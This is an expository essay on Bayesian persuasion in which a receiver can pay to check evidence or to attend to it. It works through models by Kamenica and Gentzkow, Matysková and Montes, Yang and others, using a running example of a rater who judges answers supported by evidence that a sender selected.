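# Persuasion of a receiver for whom checking and attention are costly

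## The persuasion model and three ways of checking

Bayesian persuasion is a part of information economics in which a sender chooses what evidence a receiver will see, and the receiver then takes a decision that matters to both. The sender cannot pay or threaten the receiver. He can sometimes double the chance of the decision he wants, even though the receiver reasons correctly about the evidence and knows who chose it and why. The usual examples are prosecutors deciding which tests to order, lobbyists commissioning studies and firms designing free trials.

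In the original theory, the receiver takes in the message at no cost and then decides. Real receivers skim, look things up elsewhere and sometimes catch the sender misleading them, all of which takes time or money. Since the late 2010s, a number of economists have added these costs to the model. Whether the receiver gains when the costs fall depends on assumptions that look minor at first, such as what exactly the cost is for.

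For example, a rater must approve or reject an answer. The answer may come from a person or an AI system, and it is either right or wrong. The rater cannot tell which by looking, so she relies on evidence, such as quotations from documents. The party that wants the answer approved has picked the quotations.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a utility of 1 from convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence (ties go to the prosecutor by convention, to simplify the algebra). The prosecutor gets 1 from any conviction. He designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests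 to run, and what to ask an expert witness. The law then obliges him to report the full outcome.

With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, since the probability of guilt, 0.3, is below one half. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation raises this to 60%. It always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and for an innocent one it returns "innocent" with probability 4/7 and "guilty" with probability 3/7. The judge therefore hears "guilty" in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all cases, and the defendant is guilty in half of those. She convicts after that result even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, because when the probability of guilt is exactly one half, convicting is no worse than acquitting.

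The rater's problem has the same structure. The prior, p, is the probability before any message arrives that the answer is right, which here is 0.3. A disclosure policy (economists also say "signal" or "experiment") is the sender's rule for which message to send in each state. Under its best policy, the sender shows favourable quotations for every right answer and for three in seven of the wrong ones, and shows evidence that the remaining answers are wrong. Out of 100 answers, the rater approves 60, of which 30 are wrong.

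Why can the sender not get more than 60? The limit comes from a rule about posteriors, a posterior being the probability that the answer is right after the message. Weighted by how often each one arises, the posteriors must average to the prior. If the rater could expect the message to make her more confident on average, she ought to have been more confident already. Let m be the probability of approval, r the average posterior when she approves, and s the average posterior when she rejects. Then

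m × r + (1 − m) × s = p.

The rater approves only at posteriors of at least 1/2, so r is at least 1/2. Since s is at least 0, the approval rate m can be at most 2p. The sender reaches this limit by using only two posteriors, 0 and 1/2. At p = 0.3, the limit is 0.6. Above p = 1/2, the rater approves without any evidence.

The same algebra applies to a rater for whom a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection. If she needs a posterior of t before she approves, the sender can win approval in at most a share p/t of cases. At t = 0.75 the sender gets 40 approvals in 100, only 10 of them wrong. Some kinds of checking restrain the sender in a similar way, by raising the posterior that the message must produce.

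Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the averaging rule is the only restriction, so any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can come from some policy. Under that policy, the probability of a message in a given state is the posterior on that state, times how often the message occurs, divided by the prior on that state. For the favourable message and a wrong answer, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before. They also show that the sender loses nothing by sending only a recommendation, "approve" or "reject", since any richer message can be replaced by the action it leads to, although this relies on reading being free.

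A graph of the probability of approval against the rater's belief gives the same result. The probability is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. The graph's concave envelope is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior is the highest probability of approval the sender can achieve, which is 0.6 for a prior of 0.3. The envelope touches the graph at 0 and 0.5, on either side of the prior, so those are the posteriors to use. Since 0.3 is three-fifths of the way from 0 to 0.5, the posterior of 0.5 must occur three-fifths of the time. The sender gains from persuasion only if the envelope is above the graph at the prior.

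The method goes back to Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games, and it still works when the rater can check. At some beliefs where she used to approve immediately, she may now check first. This changes the graph of the sender's payoff, so we apply the same method to the new graph.

In the solution, the rater is certain whenever she rejects and indifferent whenever she approves. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both properties hold well beyond this example, though the indifference requires some technical conditions. Because she is indifferent when she approves, the sender's evidence leaves her no better off, even though she learns something true about every answer. Without evidence, she rejects all 100 answers and makes 30 mistakes, because 30 of the answers are right. With the sender's evidence, she approves 60 and still makes 30 mistakes, because half of those are wrong. But her indifference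 also means that a little more information would help her. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that even a small amount, gathered after the result "guilty", would raise the judge's payoff.

### Commitment, and what "more informative" means

The 60% depends on commitment, meaning that the sender fixes the disclosure policy in advance, the receiver knows the policy, and the sender follows it. Without commitment, a sender who found out that an answer was wrong would still prefer to send the favourable message. The receiver would expect this and so would learn nothing from that message.

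Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the commitment assumption is strong but argue that it is weaker than it looks. Sometimes the law supplies the commitment, as when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Major medical journals supply it by refusing to consider a clinical trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling anyone. A school also commits itself when it adopts a coarse grading scale. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender may conceal results without changing the outcome, as long as whatever he reports is verifiable. If he can't commit, his gain under commitment is still an upper bound, since no other communication game with the same preferences gives him more. For the rater, commitment means that the sender has settled habits in choosing quotations and that she has seen enough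 answers to know them, which is doubtful if she meets him only once. The model also assumes that the sender can produce evidence at no cost, though Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extended the envelope method to a sender whose cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty.

The standard definition of "more informative" is the Blackwell order, under which policy A is more informative than policy B if adding noise to A can produce B. Suppose A leaves the rater at posteriors 0 and 0.6, each half of the time. Relabelling a random one in five of A's unfavourable messages as favourable raises the share of favourable messages to 0.6. Right answers with favourable messages still make up 0.3 of all cases, so the posterior after a favourable message drops to 0.5. This is the sender's best policy from the example, which is therefore less informative than A. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly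 Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) gives an equivalent definition in a footnote, which is that every expected-utility maximiser prefers A to B. With two states and two messages per policy, A is more informative exactly when B's posteriors lie between A's.

Many pairs of policies cannot be ranked by how much they reveal. Suppose one policy produces posteriors of 0 and 0.5, and another produces posteriors of 0.2 and 0.9. A strict rater who needs 0.8 before approving learns nothing useful from the first policy but benefits from the second. A lenient rater who approves at anything above 0.1 benefits only from the first, because only a posterior of 0 would change her mind. So the claim that the sender revealed less is sometimes neither true nor false unless it specifies the rater.

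### What the receiver pays for

"Checking" covers several activities, and it matters a good deal which of them a model allows.

The most obvious way to check is to find out the truth independently. In Matysková and Montes's model, the receiver sees the message and can then buy her own information about the state, as much or as little as she wants. For example, a politician reads the tobacco industry's study and then orders some research, or a customer tries the car the dealer lets her inspect and then searches online. Similarly, the rater can put the quotations aside and work out the answer afresh or look it up elsewhere. The sender can't limit what the receiver can find by hiding information. The message still matters because it sets the belief she starts from, which affects how much more information is worth buying.

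The receiver can instead put her effort into reading the sender's message. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, Bloedel and Segal (2019) give her no source other than the message, which takes effort to absorb and which she perceives imperfectly. Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, illustrates this with an online retailer whose customers decide how long to spend on a page and in what order to scan it. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, likewise makes the receiver's access to the sender's information depend on how much effort she puts into attending to it. The rater does this kind of reading when she goes through long quotations closely enough to see what they support, but however hard she works, she cannot learn more from them than they contain.

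Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, study an intermediate case. Their receiver also cannot learn more than the sender makes available, but her attention cost depends on how much she learns about the state, not on how much of the message she deciphers. They think their model better describes processing available data, while Bloedel and Segal's better describes deciphering direct communication. A rater sorting through a table of figures is closer to the first case, and one trying to work out what a rambling memo recommends is closer to the second.

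The receiver can also test whether the message is a lie. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) gives messages a literal meaning, so "the answer is right" is a lie whenever the answer is wrong. A detector flags each lie with some probability d and never flags a true statement. For the rater, this would mean opening the cited document to check whether the quoted words are there and mean what the sender says they mean. A genuine quotation that misleads by leaving out the next paragraph could well pass this check.

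In the two-state model, a flag reveals the state, while the absence of a flag only shifts the odds. If the sender keeps to the policy of the example and d is 0.5, then unflagged favourable messages consist of 0.3 right answers and 0.15 wrong ones, and the posterior rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Min and Ederer distinguish this kind of detection from detecting the state, where the receiver learns the truth with some probability whatever the message was. Their detector also works automatically, at no cost to the receiver.

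In *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022), a sender who knows the state makes a claim about it, and the receiver chooses whether to carry out a costly inspection. Lie detection serves the receiver better than verifying the state, although the latter seems more thorough, because lie detection gives senders with moderately good or very good news a reason to be truthful. The setting has no commitment and more than two states, so the ranking may not hold for the rater. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the kinds of checking as interchangeable.

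### Fees, entropy and budgets

The simplest cost is a fixed fee. The receiver pays c for one check, which reveals whether the answer is right with probability q and otherwise reveals nothing. Let each wrong decision cost her 1. If she is about to approve at a posterior of 1/2, she is wrong half of the time, and a check would prevent that error with probability q, so it is worth q/2. When q is 0.8, she would pay up to 0.4. She cannot buy a partial check for a lower fee. Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier used a close relative of this cost in 2020, a fixed fee for a two-outcome test of fixed precision, and Matysková and Montes attribute some of the differences between the two models to that rigidity.

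The alternative lets the receiver choose any degree of precision and charges her accordingly. This is the approach of rational inattention, a theory that goes back to the economist Christopher Sims. It assumes, as Maćkowiak, Matejka and Wiederholt (2023), in *Rational Inattention*, put it in their review, that people cannot process all the available information but can choose which pieces to attend to. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For a belief x that the answer is right, it is

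H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x),

which is zero when the rater is certain either way and peaks at ln 2, about 0.693, when x is 1/2. The cost of learning is then

λ × (H before learning − the average of H after learning),

where λ is the price of attention. A rater at 1/2 who wants to be certain pays 0.693λ. If she settles for ending up at 0.9 or 0.1, she pays 0.693λ − 0.325λ = 0.368λ. Slightly more than half the price of certainty thus brings her chance of a mistake down from 50% to 10%. The last stretch is the expensive part. The curve H becomes infinitely steep at 0 and 1, so a receiver with this cost never buys complete certainty, and some mistakes always remain unless the sender removes them. Lipnowski and colleagues charge instead for the squared distance between the beliefs before and after, mainly because it makes the problem solvable by hand. That curve has no infinitely steep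 ends.

Entropy can be used to measure the difference between reading a message and learning the state. Bloedel and Segal make the cost of reading proportional to the mutual information between the message and what the receiver perceives of it, which is the fall in her uncertainty about the message. They split this mutual information into what she learns about the state and what she learns about noise that the sender put into the message.

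In the rater example, reading the sender's best policy without error costs 0.673λ. Of that, 0.195λ is for information about the answer, and the other 0.478λ is for finding out whether a wrong answer was one of the three in seven that the sender presented as correct. Reading a fully revealing message would cost 0.611λ, all of it for information about the answer, so the sender's policy costs more to read and tells the rater less. Under Lipnowski and colleagues' approach, the rater's cost depends only on what she learns about the state, so the noise in the sender's policy would add nothing to it.

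The third form of cost is a hard budget. The rater can make at most b checks per answer or, in models of attention, can process only a limited amount of mutual information. She chooses only where to check, whereas under a price she also chooses how much. If she has two checks and the sender has supplied six quotations, she has to pick two, and she saves nothing by leaving a check unused.

### Four measures of the damage

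"Does cheaper checking help?" has at least four readings, because there are four things one might count.

- The sender's gain is the number of approvals beyond those that full disclosure would bring. Kamenica and Gentzkow measure gain from a different starting point, a receiver with no information, which in the example makes it 0.6 instead of 0.3. Full disclosure is the better baseline for measuring distortion, since approving a right answer harms nobody.
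- The informativeness of the message is its place in the Blackwell order, where it has one.
- Wrong approvals are the probability that an answer is wrong and the rater approves it, per answer rated.
- The receiver's total loss is the expected cost of her wrong decisions, in both directions, plus what she spends on checking.

The sender's gain is easy to confuse with the rate of wrong approvals. The gain is the share of answers approved minus the share that are right, which equals the rate of wrong approvals minus the rate of wrong rejections. The two measures are therefore equal only when the rater approves every right answer. If an inattentive rater judges 100 answers, approving 20 wrong ones and rejecting 5 right ones, the sender's gain is 0.15 and the rate of wrong approvals is 0.20.

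The other measures diverge even in the simplest cases. The table keeps the prior at 0.3 and the loss from a wrong decision at 1. In the bottom row, the rater buys a perfectly reliable check for a fee of 0.4 every time the sender recommends approval.

| Case | Posteriors after the message | Sender's gain | Wrong approvals | Receiver's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
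| No disclosure | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Sender's best policy, no checks | 0 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Same policy, every recommendation checked | 0 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

When the sender is silent, the rater makes no wrong approvals, but she loses as much as she does to the most skilful persuader because she wrongly rejects good answers instead. Checking every recommendation eliminates wrong approvals and the sender's gain, but it reduces the total loss by only a fifth because she pays the fee on 60 of every 100 answers. At a fee of 0.5, the total loss would return to 0.30, even with no wrong approvals. An employer who counts wrong approvals would consider that a success, but a rater who bears the cost herself would be no better off.

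The sender's message can also become less informative without changing either party's payoff. In Min and Ederer's model, this happens when weak lie detection gets somewhat better. Someone who studied only the messages would conclude that the improvement had done harm. The sender in that model can respond to the detector, whereas the bottom row of the table holds the disclosure policy fixed. A sender who knew the fee in advance would have chosen a different policy.

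## The case that cheaper checking restrains the sender

If the sender ignores the rater's ability to check and recommends 60 answers, then at a fee of 0.4 she checks them all and approves only the 30 that are right. He can do better by making his recommendations just reliable enough that a check is no longer worth buying. This happens when her posterior that a recommended answer is right reaches 0.6. He then gets 50 approvals, 20 of them for wrong answers, which is still fewer than the 60 he got when she could not check at all.

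The argument that cheaper checking restrains senders generalises this example. The less a check costs, the more reliable a recommendation must be for the rater to accept it unchecked. In the simplest version of the model, a lower fee hurts the sender and helps the rater, and nobody pays for a check.

### The cap under a fixed fee

The cap derived here is a calculation for the running example, not a published theorem, and it needs only the envelope method. Suppose that a check always reveals whether the answer is right, that its cost to the rater is c < 1/2, and that any wrong decision gives her a loss of 1. After the message, she believes that the answer is right with probability x. Her expected loss is 1 − x if she approves unchecked, x if she rejects unchecked, and c if she checks, since she then decides correctly. She therefore approves unchecked when x is at least 1 − c, rejects unchecked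 when x is below c, and checks in between.

The sender's chance of approval is 0 for beliefs below c. Between c and 1 − c it is x, because the rater approves a checked answer only if it is right. From 1 − c upwards it is 1. The concave envelope of this graph is a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 1 − c, and flat after that. The line has a height of x/(1 − c), which is above x, so it passes over the whole stretch where the rater checks. The sender's best posteriors are 0 and 1 − c, and for a prior p below 1 − c,

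approvals = p/(1 − c), and the sender's gain = p/(1 − c) − p = pc/(1 − c).

Matysková and Montes find a corresponding threshold for a buyer who can pay a fixed fee for an imperfect test. With a perfect test, the threshold is also 1 − c.

Every right answer gets the favourable message, so the gain equals the rate of wrong approvals. It also equals the rater's total loss, because she makes no wrong rejections and pays no fees. For p = 0.3, the cap is as follows.

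| Fee c | Posterior needed for approval | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of wrong answers presented as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 43% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.316 | 0.016 | 2% |

A fee above 0.5 does not restrain the sender, because even a rater whose belief is 1/2 would rather guess than pay to check. Cutting the fee from 0.5 to 0.4 removes a third of the wrong approvals. At low fees, wrong approvals are close to pc, so halving the fee roughly halves them.

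The rater also starts to benefit from the sender's evidence, which did not help her when she could not check. At a fee of 0.2, a rater with no evidence would check every answer and lose 0.2 on each, and the sender's evidence reduces that loss to 0.075.

The rater never checks in any row of the table. At a posterior of 1 − c she is indifferent between approving and checking, and a sender who did not want to rely on her approving in that case could make his message very slightly more reliable. If she lost access to the sources when the fee was 0.05, wrong approvals would rise from about 2 in 100 answers to 30 in 100. Someone who went through her records might still conclude that she did not need access, because she had never looked anything up.

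When checks are perfect, the sender never lets the receiver check, because he has nothing to gain from it. If she checks an answer, she approves it only when it is right. He could get the same result by telling her the truth about that answer, and his best policy gets him more than the truth would. He may gain, however, from provoking an unreliable check, which lets some wrong answers through.

The threat of checking also restrains a sender who would otherwise disclose nothing. If p is 0.6 and the rater cannot check, she approves all 100 answers, and 40 of them are wrong. If she can check for a fee of 0.2, she needs a posterior of at least 0.8 to approve an answer unseen. The sender therefore has to identify 25 of the wrong answers, and she approves the other 75, of which 15 are wrong.

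Higher stakes have the same effect as a lower fee. If a wrong decision costs the rater L instead of 1, she approves unchecked when (1 − x)L is at most c, so the posterior she needs is 1 − c/L and wrong approvals are pc/(L − c). A fee of 0.2 when mistakes cost 4 is therefore equivalent to a fee of 0.05 when they cost 1. L includes only the rater's own loss, however much the mistake costs her employer. If a mistake costs her ten cents of bonus and a check takes five cents' worth of her time, c/L is one half and the sender can act as though checking were impossible.

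### Receivers who choose how much to learn

A fixed fee for complete certainty is a crude description of research. Matysková and Montes instead let the receiver acquire any amount of information. Their model allows any finite number of states and actions, and any preferences for the sender and receiver. Its information costs are uniformly posterior-separable, which means they have the same form as the entropy cost but can use any strictly concave measure of uncertainty in place of entropy. The squared-distance cost that Lipnowski and colleagues use is one example.

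Their main theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver learns nothing on her own. The proof replaces the information she would buy with messages from the sender. Suppose the cost is entropy with λ = 0.5, and the sender uses the policy that was best when the rater could not check, which leaves her belief at 1/2 in 60 cases out of 100. She then buys information until her belief is either 0.88 or 0.12, with equal probability, and approves at 0.88, so the sender gets 30 approvals. If he instead split the favourable message into two that moved her belief straight to 0.88 or 0.12, she would make the same decisions. He would lose nothing, and she would save about 0.10 per answer rated.

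The substitution works only if she does not start learning again at 0.88. She doesn't, because if more information had been worth the effort at that belief, she would have gathered it in her own research. The sender can also improve on that research. At 0.12 she was rejecting some right answers, about 4 in every 100 rated, which he has no reason to allow. His best posteriors are 0 and 0.88, which bring him 34 approvals, 4 of them wrong.

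This argument requires that acquiring information in two steps cost the same as acquiring it in one, at a rate that does not depend on what the receiver already believes. Matysková and Montes construct an example in which learning becomes less costly as she becomes better informed, perhaps because she now knows where to look. Giving her the information she would have gathered herself would then only encourage her to gather more, and in the example the sender prefers to leave some of the learning to her. The receiver must also be free to choose any kind of information, as the sender is, so that the sender can provide whatever she would have learned.

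Other equilibria can exist in which the receiver does some learning. They give the sender the same payoff and the receiver no more than she gets when the sender provides the information so that she doesn't have to learn it herself. With two states and two actions, no such equilibria exist when the sender gains from persuasion.

The theorem turns the problem into ordinary persuasion with a restricted set of posteriors. Each action has a non-learning region, the set of beliefs at which the receiver takes that action immediately because further information is not worth its cost. The sender need only consider posteriors at the corners of these regions, and he needs no more posteriors than there are states. With an entropy cost, the number of corners is finite, so one can find his best policy by listing the candidates and comparing them.

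For the rater, Matysková and Montes's formula says that she approves without learning when

x·e^(−1/λ) + (1 − x)·e^(1/λ) ≤ 1.

The number above λ in each exponent is what she would gain in that state by rejecting instead of approving, which is −1 if the answer is right and +1 if it is wrong. Solving for x gives a threshold of e^(1/λ)/(1 + e^(1/λ)), which they also report for a buyer deciding whether to buy a music record. The cap itself is a further calculation from their formula. Dividing p by the threshold gives approvals of p(1 + e^(−1/λ)), so the sender's gain is

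p·e^(−1/λ).

At p = 0.3, this is 0.182 for λ = 2, 0.110 for λ = 1, 0.041 for λ = 0.5 and 0.005 for λ = 0.25. A high enough fixed fee removed the threat, but no value of λ does. A rater whose belief is exactly 1/2 always finds a little information worth buying, because under an entropy cost the first small amount costs almost nothing.

λ and c have different units, so a fair comparison has to match them. One way is to set them so that complete certainty has the same cost for a rater at 1/2. The next table uses this method for three kinds of cost and gives the rate of wrong approvals, calculated for the running example.

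| Price of certainty for a rater at 1/2 | Fixed fee | Entropy cost | Squared-distance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.129 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.0003 | 0 |

The flexible rater is much harder to mislead because she can buy a small amount of information, while the fixed-fee rater has to pay for all of it. Certainty also becomes cheaper for her as her doubts shrink, whereas the fixed fee is the same at a belief of 0.9 as at 0.5. With the squared-distance cost, the sender reveals everything once the price of certainty at 1/2 falls to 0.25, because any remaining doubt would be worth resolving. The direction of the effect is the same in all three columns, but at a price of 0.2 the fixed fee allows eight times as many wrong approvals as the entropy cost. A numerical estimate of how far cheaper checking restrains a sender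 is therefore of little use unless we know what kind of cost people face.

Matysková and Montes's formula can also be used to compare how much the threat of checking limits different errors. In a simple example, approving a slightly wrong answer lowers the rater's payoff by 1, and approving a dangerous one lowers it by 3. If she cannot learn anything herself, then for each right answer in the recommended group, the sender can include one slightly wrong answer, or a third of a dangerous one, and still have her approve the group. If she can check at an entropy cost with λ = 1, he can include only 0.37 of a slightly wrong answer or 0.03 of a dangerous one. The threat of checking therefore reduces the number of slight errors he can include by a factor of less than three, and the number of dangerous errors by a factor of about ten.

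### Who gains when learning gets cheaper

Matysková and Montes prove in general that the sender's payoff never falls when the receiver's price λ rises. If the receiver chooses not to learn at some belief, she makes the same choice at a higher price, because not learning still costs nothing and every alternative has become more expensive. The non-learning regions therefore never shrink as λ rises, so the sender keeps every policy he had and may gain new ones. Conversely, cheaper learning can take options away from him. In their 2023 journal version, Matysková and Montes describe this effect as a growing "threat" that the receiver will gather information herself.

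The general result for the receiver covers two states and two actions, as in the rater's situation. It holds if the sender gains from persuasion at every price and some ties in his preferences are ruled out. If he and the receiver want the same action in each state, he tells her everything at every price, so a lower price changes nothing. If he wants the same action whatever the state, as the sender in the running example does, his message leaves her with a posterior of either 0 or the lowest value at which she takes that action without learning. Cheaper learning raises the second posterior and leaves the first at 0, so the message becomes more informative in the Blackwell sense. She also pays nothing for information before or after the change, so she is at least as well off.

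Together, the two results make this position attractive. We would normally have to weigh the rater's better decisions against what she spends on checks, but here she spends nothing, and the sender makes the whole adjustment.

### When some checks do take place

In *Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang 2024), the threat of checking still restrains the sender, but the receiver carries out some of the checks. The sender is an online platform that earns a commission on each sale, so it wants to sell as much as possible. The receivers are its customers. Product quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the price is 0.6, and a customer who buys gets a payoff of the quality minus the price. If customers cannot check, the platform recommends every product with a quality above 0.2. The recommended products have an average quality of 0.6, so customers are just willing to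 buy. The platform sells 80% of its products, and the customers' average payoff is zero.

Yang then lets the customer pay 0.01 for a check that reveals the exact quality with probability 0.9 and otherwise reveals nothing. The platform's best policy now has three messages:

- Products below 0.34 get no recommendation, and the customer does not buy them.
- Products between 0.50 and 0.92 get the message "buy immediately", and the customer buys them without checking.
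- Products between 0.34 and 0.50, together with those above 0.92, get a plain recommendation. The customer checks them and buys unless the check shows a quality below 0.6.

The platform's payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.516. Full disclosure would give it 0.4, so its gain from persuasion drops from 0.4 to 0.116. Yang reports that the customer's payoff rises from 0 to 0.0755, although the printed cutoffs imply about 0.070 after subtracting the cost of checking. Either way, the customer gets most of the 0.08 that full disclosure would bring.

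The platform groups the best products with mediocre ones and sends customers to check both because it faces a different constraint in each of the two groups of recommended products. In the "buy immediately" group, it has to keep the customer from checking. Including a product worth more than the price helps by making a check more likely to be a waste of money, and it helps equally whether the product's quality is 0.7 or 0.95. The platform therefore uses the moderately good products here. The only bad products it mixes in are those worth just under the price, since discovering one of them would save the customer little.

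The platform accepts that customers will check products in the group with the plain recommendation. It only needs them to still buy when a check fails, which requires an average quality of at least 0.6. The excellent products raise the average the most, and checking doesn't reduce their sales because customers also buy them after a successful check. Including them keeps the average high enough for the group to also contain products between 0.34 and 0.50, one in ten of which gets sold because the check fails. Customers check 24% of all products under this policy.

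Yang also shows why no message leads the customer to check a product and then reject it if the check fails. The platform would do better to reveal the quality of such products outright. The bad ones would go unsold as before, and the good ones would sell every time instead of nine times in ten.

The platform's payoff rises with the cost of a check, as the sender's does in Matysková and Montes's model, and falls as the check becomes more reliable. If the check never fails, the platform has no use for the third message, because a checked product below the price never sells. It goes back to recommending everything above a single cutoff, and customers never check. Yang proves that cheaper checks then make the platform reveal more and leave the customer better off. With the same price and uniform qualities, Yang's formula puts the cutoff at 0.50 for a fee of 0.01, at about 0.38 for a fee of 0.04,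 and at 0.20 for a fee of 0.1. The platform would also use a cutoff of 0.20 if customers could not check at all, so fees above 0.1 do not restrain it.

A customer who can repeat a failed check as often as she likes is in much the same position as one with a perfect check. A check is equally likely to fail at every quality, so she learns nothing about the product from a failure. If the first attempt was worth the money, so is the next, and she keeps trying until she succeeds.

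The same property explains why the platform keeps its old policy when checking is not the customer's choice. Suppose every product goes through a check that succeeds with probability 0.9, whatever the platform says about it. When the check succeeds, the platform's message makes no difference. When it fails, the customer is in the same position as someone who cannot check. The platform can influence only the second case, so it designs its policy for that case and keeps its cutoff of 0.2. In the rater's case, the check would be an audit that her employer runs on every answer, whatever evidence the sender supplies, and the sender's policy would stay at posteriors of 0 and 1/2.

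Compulsory checks can be useful even when the sender's policy doesn't change. In the running example, an audit with a reliability of 0.9 would catch nine in ten of the wrong answers the sender recommends, reducing wrong approvals from 0.3 to 0.03. In Yang's market, the platform's sales would fall to 0.44, below the 0.516 it gets when customers decide for themselves. But compulsory checks give the sender no reason to become more honest, because he can't avoid them by doing so.

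Some receivers also check when the sender doesn't know their cost of checking. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) give each receiver a private cost of checking, drawn uniformly between zero and an upper limit. No single posterior now deters every receiver at the least cost to the sender. When disclosure costs him nothing, a lower limit still always reduces his payoff, but in two stages. With p = 0.3, the paper's formulas imply that reducing the limit to 0.75 lowers wrong approvals from 0.3 to 0.1 because more receivers check, while the sender's policy stays the same. He makes his recommendations more reliable only when the limit is below 0.75. At a limit of 0.5, he raises the posterior for approval to 0.71, and wrong approvals fall to about 0.05.

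That is half of what the sender could achieve if he knew that every check cost 0.25, the average in that case. His ignorance of individual costs therefore reduces wrong approvals further, although some receivers now incur the cost of checking.

### What the position depends on

This argument requires that the sender can reveal information at no cost to himself, which lets him provide whatever the receiver would otherwise have researched herself. Lukyanov and Safaryan show that if disclosure is expensive enough, the sender can gain from cheaper checks, because he can leave part of the persuading to some receivers who hear unfavourable news and then find out for themselves that the state is good.

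Whether cheaper checking restrains the sender also depends on whether the sender can commit. *Checking Cheap Talk* finds that partial verification can only reduce the set of posteriors available to a sender who commits, but has an ambiguous effect on the payoff of a sender who does not. In *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver 2025), the sender cannot commit and the receiver's cost of checking is private. Whenever communication has any influence, senders in bad states lie by imitating those in good states. The receiver checks every message above a certain threshold with positive probability, so a threat of checking that is never carried out would not be enough to keep the sender honest.

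The exact timing of the receiver's decision about checking seems to matter less. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification* (Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh, 2026), the receiver chooses a probability of checking after seeing the sender's policy but before seeing the message. The sender again discloses at least as much as he would if checking were impossible. A less informative policy would make her check more and would persuade her less often when the check failed.

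Assuming that the sender commits to a policy is especially demanding when the receiver never checks. At a fee of 0.2, the rater approves if she knows that 80% of recommended answers are right, but checks if only 70% are. If she never checks, she has to learn the rate some other way, perhaps by finding out later which answers were wrong or by seeing a record of the sender's accuracy that someone else publishes. Otherwise the sender could lower his standards without her being able to tell. A few checks made just to test the sender might therefore be worth the fee, but the models give her no reason to make them because they assume she already knows the policy.

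Montes (2025), in *Existence of equilibria in persuasion games with costly information acquisition*, gives an example in which the receivers' cost is uniformly posterior-separable but the sender has no optimal policy. A stronger version of this condition on the cost rules this out.

Cheaper checking is less certain to help the receiver than to harm the sender. Matysková and Montes prove that the receiver gains when there are two states and two actions, but in their example with five actions, cheaper checking leads the sender to reveal less and leaves the receiver worse off.

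## The case that cheaper checking can leave the receiver worse off

A receiver who depends on a sender can be worse off when checking gets cheaper, because the sender considers her costs when he chooses his evidence. If lower costs lead him to give her less evidence, she may lose more than she saves on checking. Someone who decides alone does not face this risk, since she can always go on deciding as she did before. Economists have built models in which cheaper checking hurts the receiver for quite different reasons, and an assumption that rules out one reason may not rule out the others.

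### Saying less to prevent further learning

In the five-action example by Matysková and Montes, the receiver never checks, so any harm has to come through the message. In the rater's version, she scores each answer −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 instead of approving or rejecting it. Right and wrong answers are equally common. She thinks right answers deserve 2 and wrong ones −2, and her loss is the squared distance between the score she gives and the score she thinks the answer deserves. The sender also wants right answers to score higher than wrong ones, but he thinks the proper scores are 1 and −1, and he measures his loss the same way from those.

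Suppose first that she cannot check. The sender loses 1 on every answer if he reveals everything, because she gives scores of 2 and −2, and also if he reveals nothing, because she always gives 0. He does better by revealing only some information. When her probability that an answer is right is x, her best score is the whole number nearest to 4x − 2. At 0.875 she is indifferent between 1 and 2, and by the usual convention she gives the 1 that the sender prefers. His best policy therefore leaves her with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.875. She then scores every answer 1 or −1, and one in eight of these scores has the wrong sign. His average loss is 0.5 and hers is 2.

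Now suppose she can learn at an entropy cost with λ = 15. At a belief of 0.875 she is undecided between two scores, so a little information is worth acquiring, and it would sometimes make her confident enough to give a 2. To prevent that, the sender has to leave her at a belief where a score of 1 is clearly the best choice, which means making her less sure that the answer is right. His new posteriors are 0.156 and 0.844. She still acquires no information, but more of her scores now have the wrong sign. The table shows how the example changes as the cost of learning falls, with losses calculated from Matysková and Montes's formulas.

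| Price of learning (λ) | Posteriors after the message | Receiver's total loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning impossible | 0.125 and 0.875 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.156 and 0.844 | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.173 and 0.827 | 2.38 | 0.69 |
| Just above 6 | 0.209 and 0.791 | 2.67 | 0.83 |
| Below 6 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

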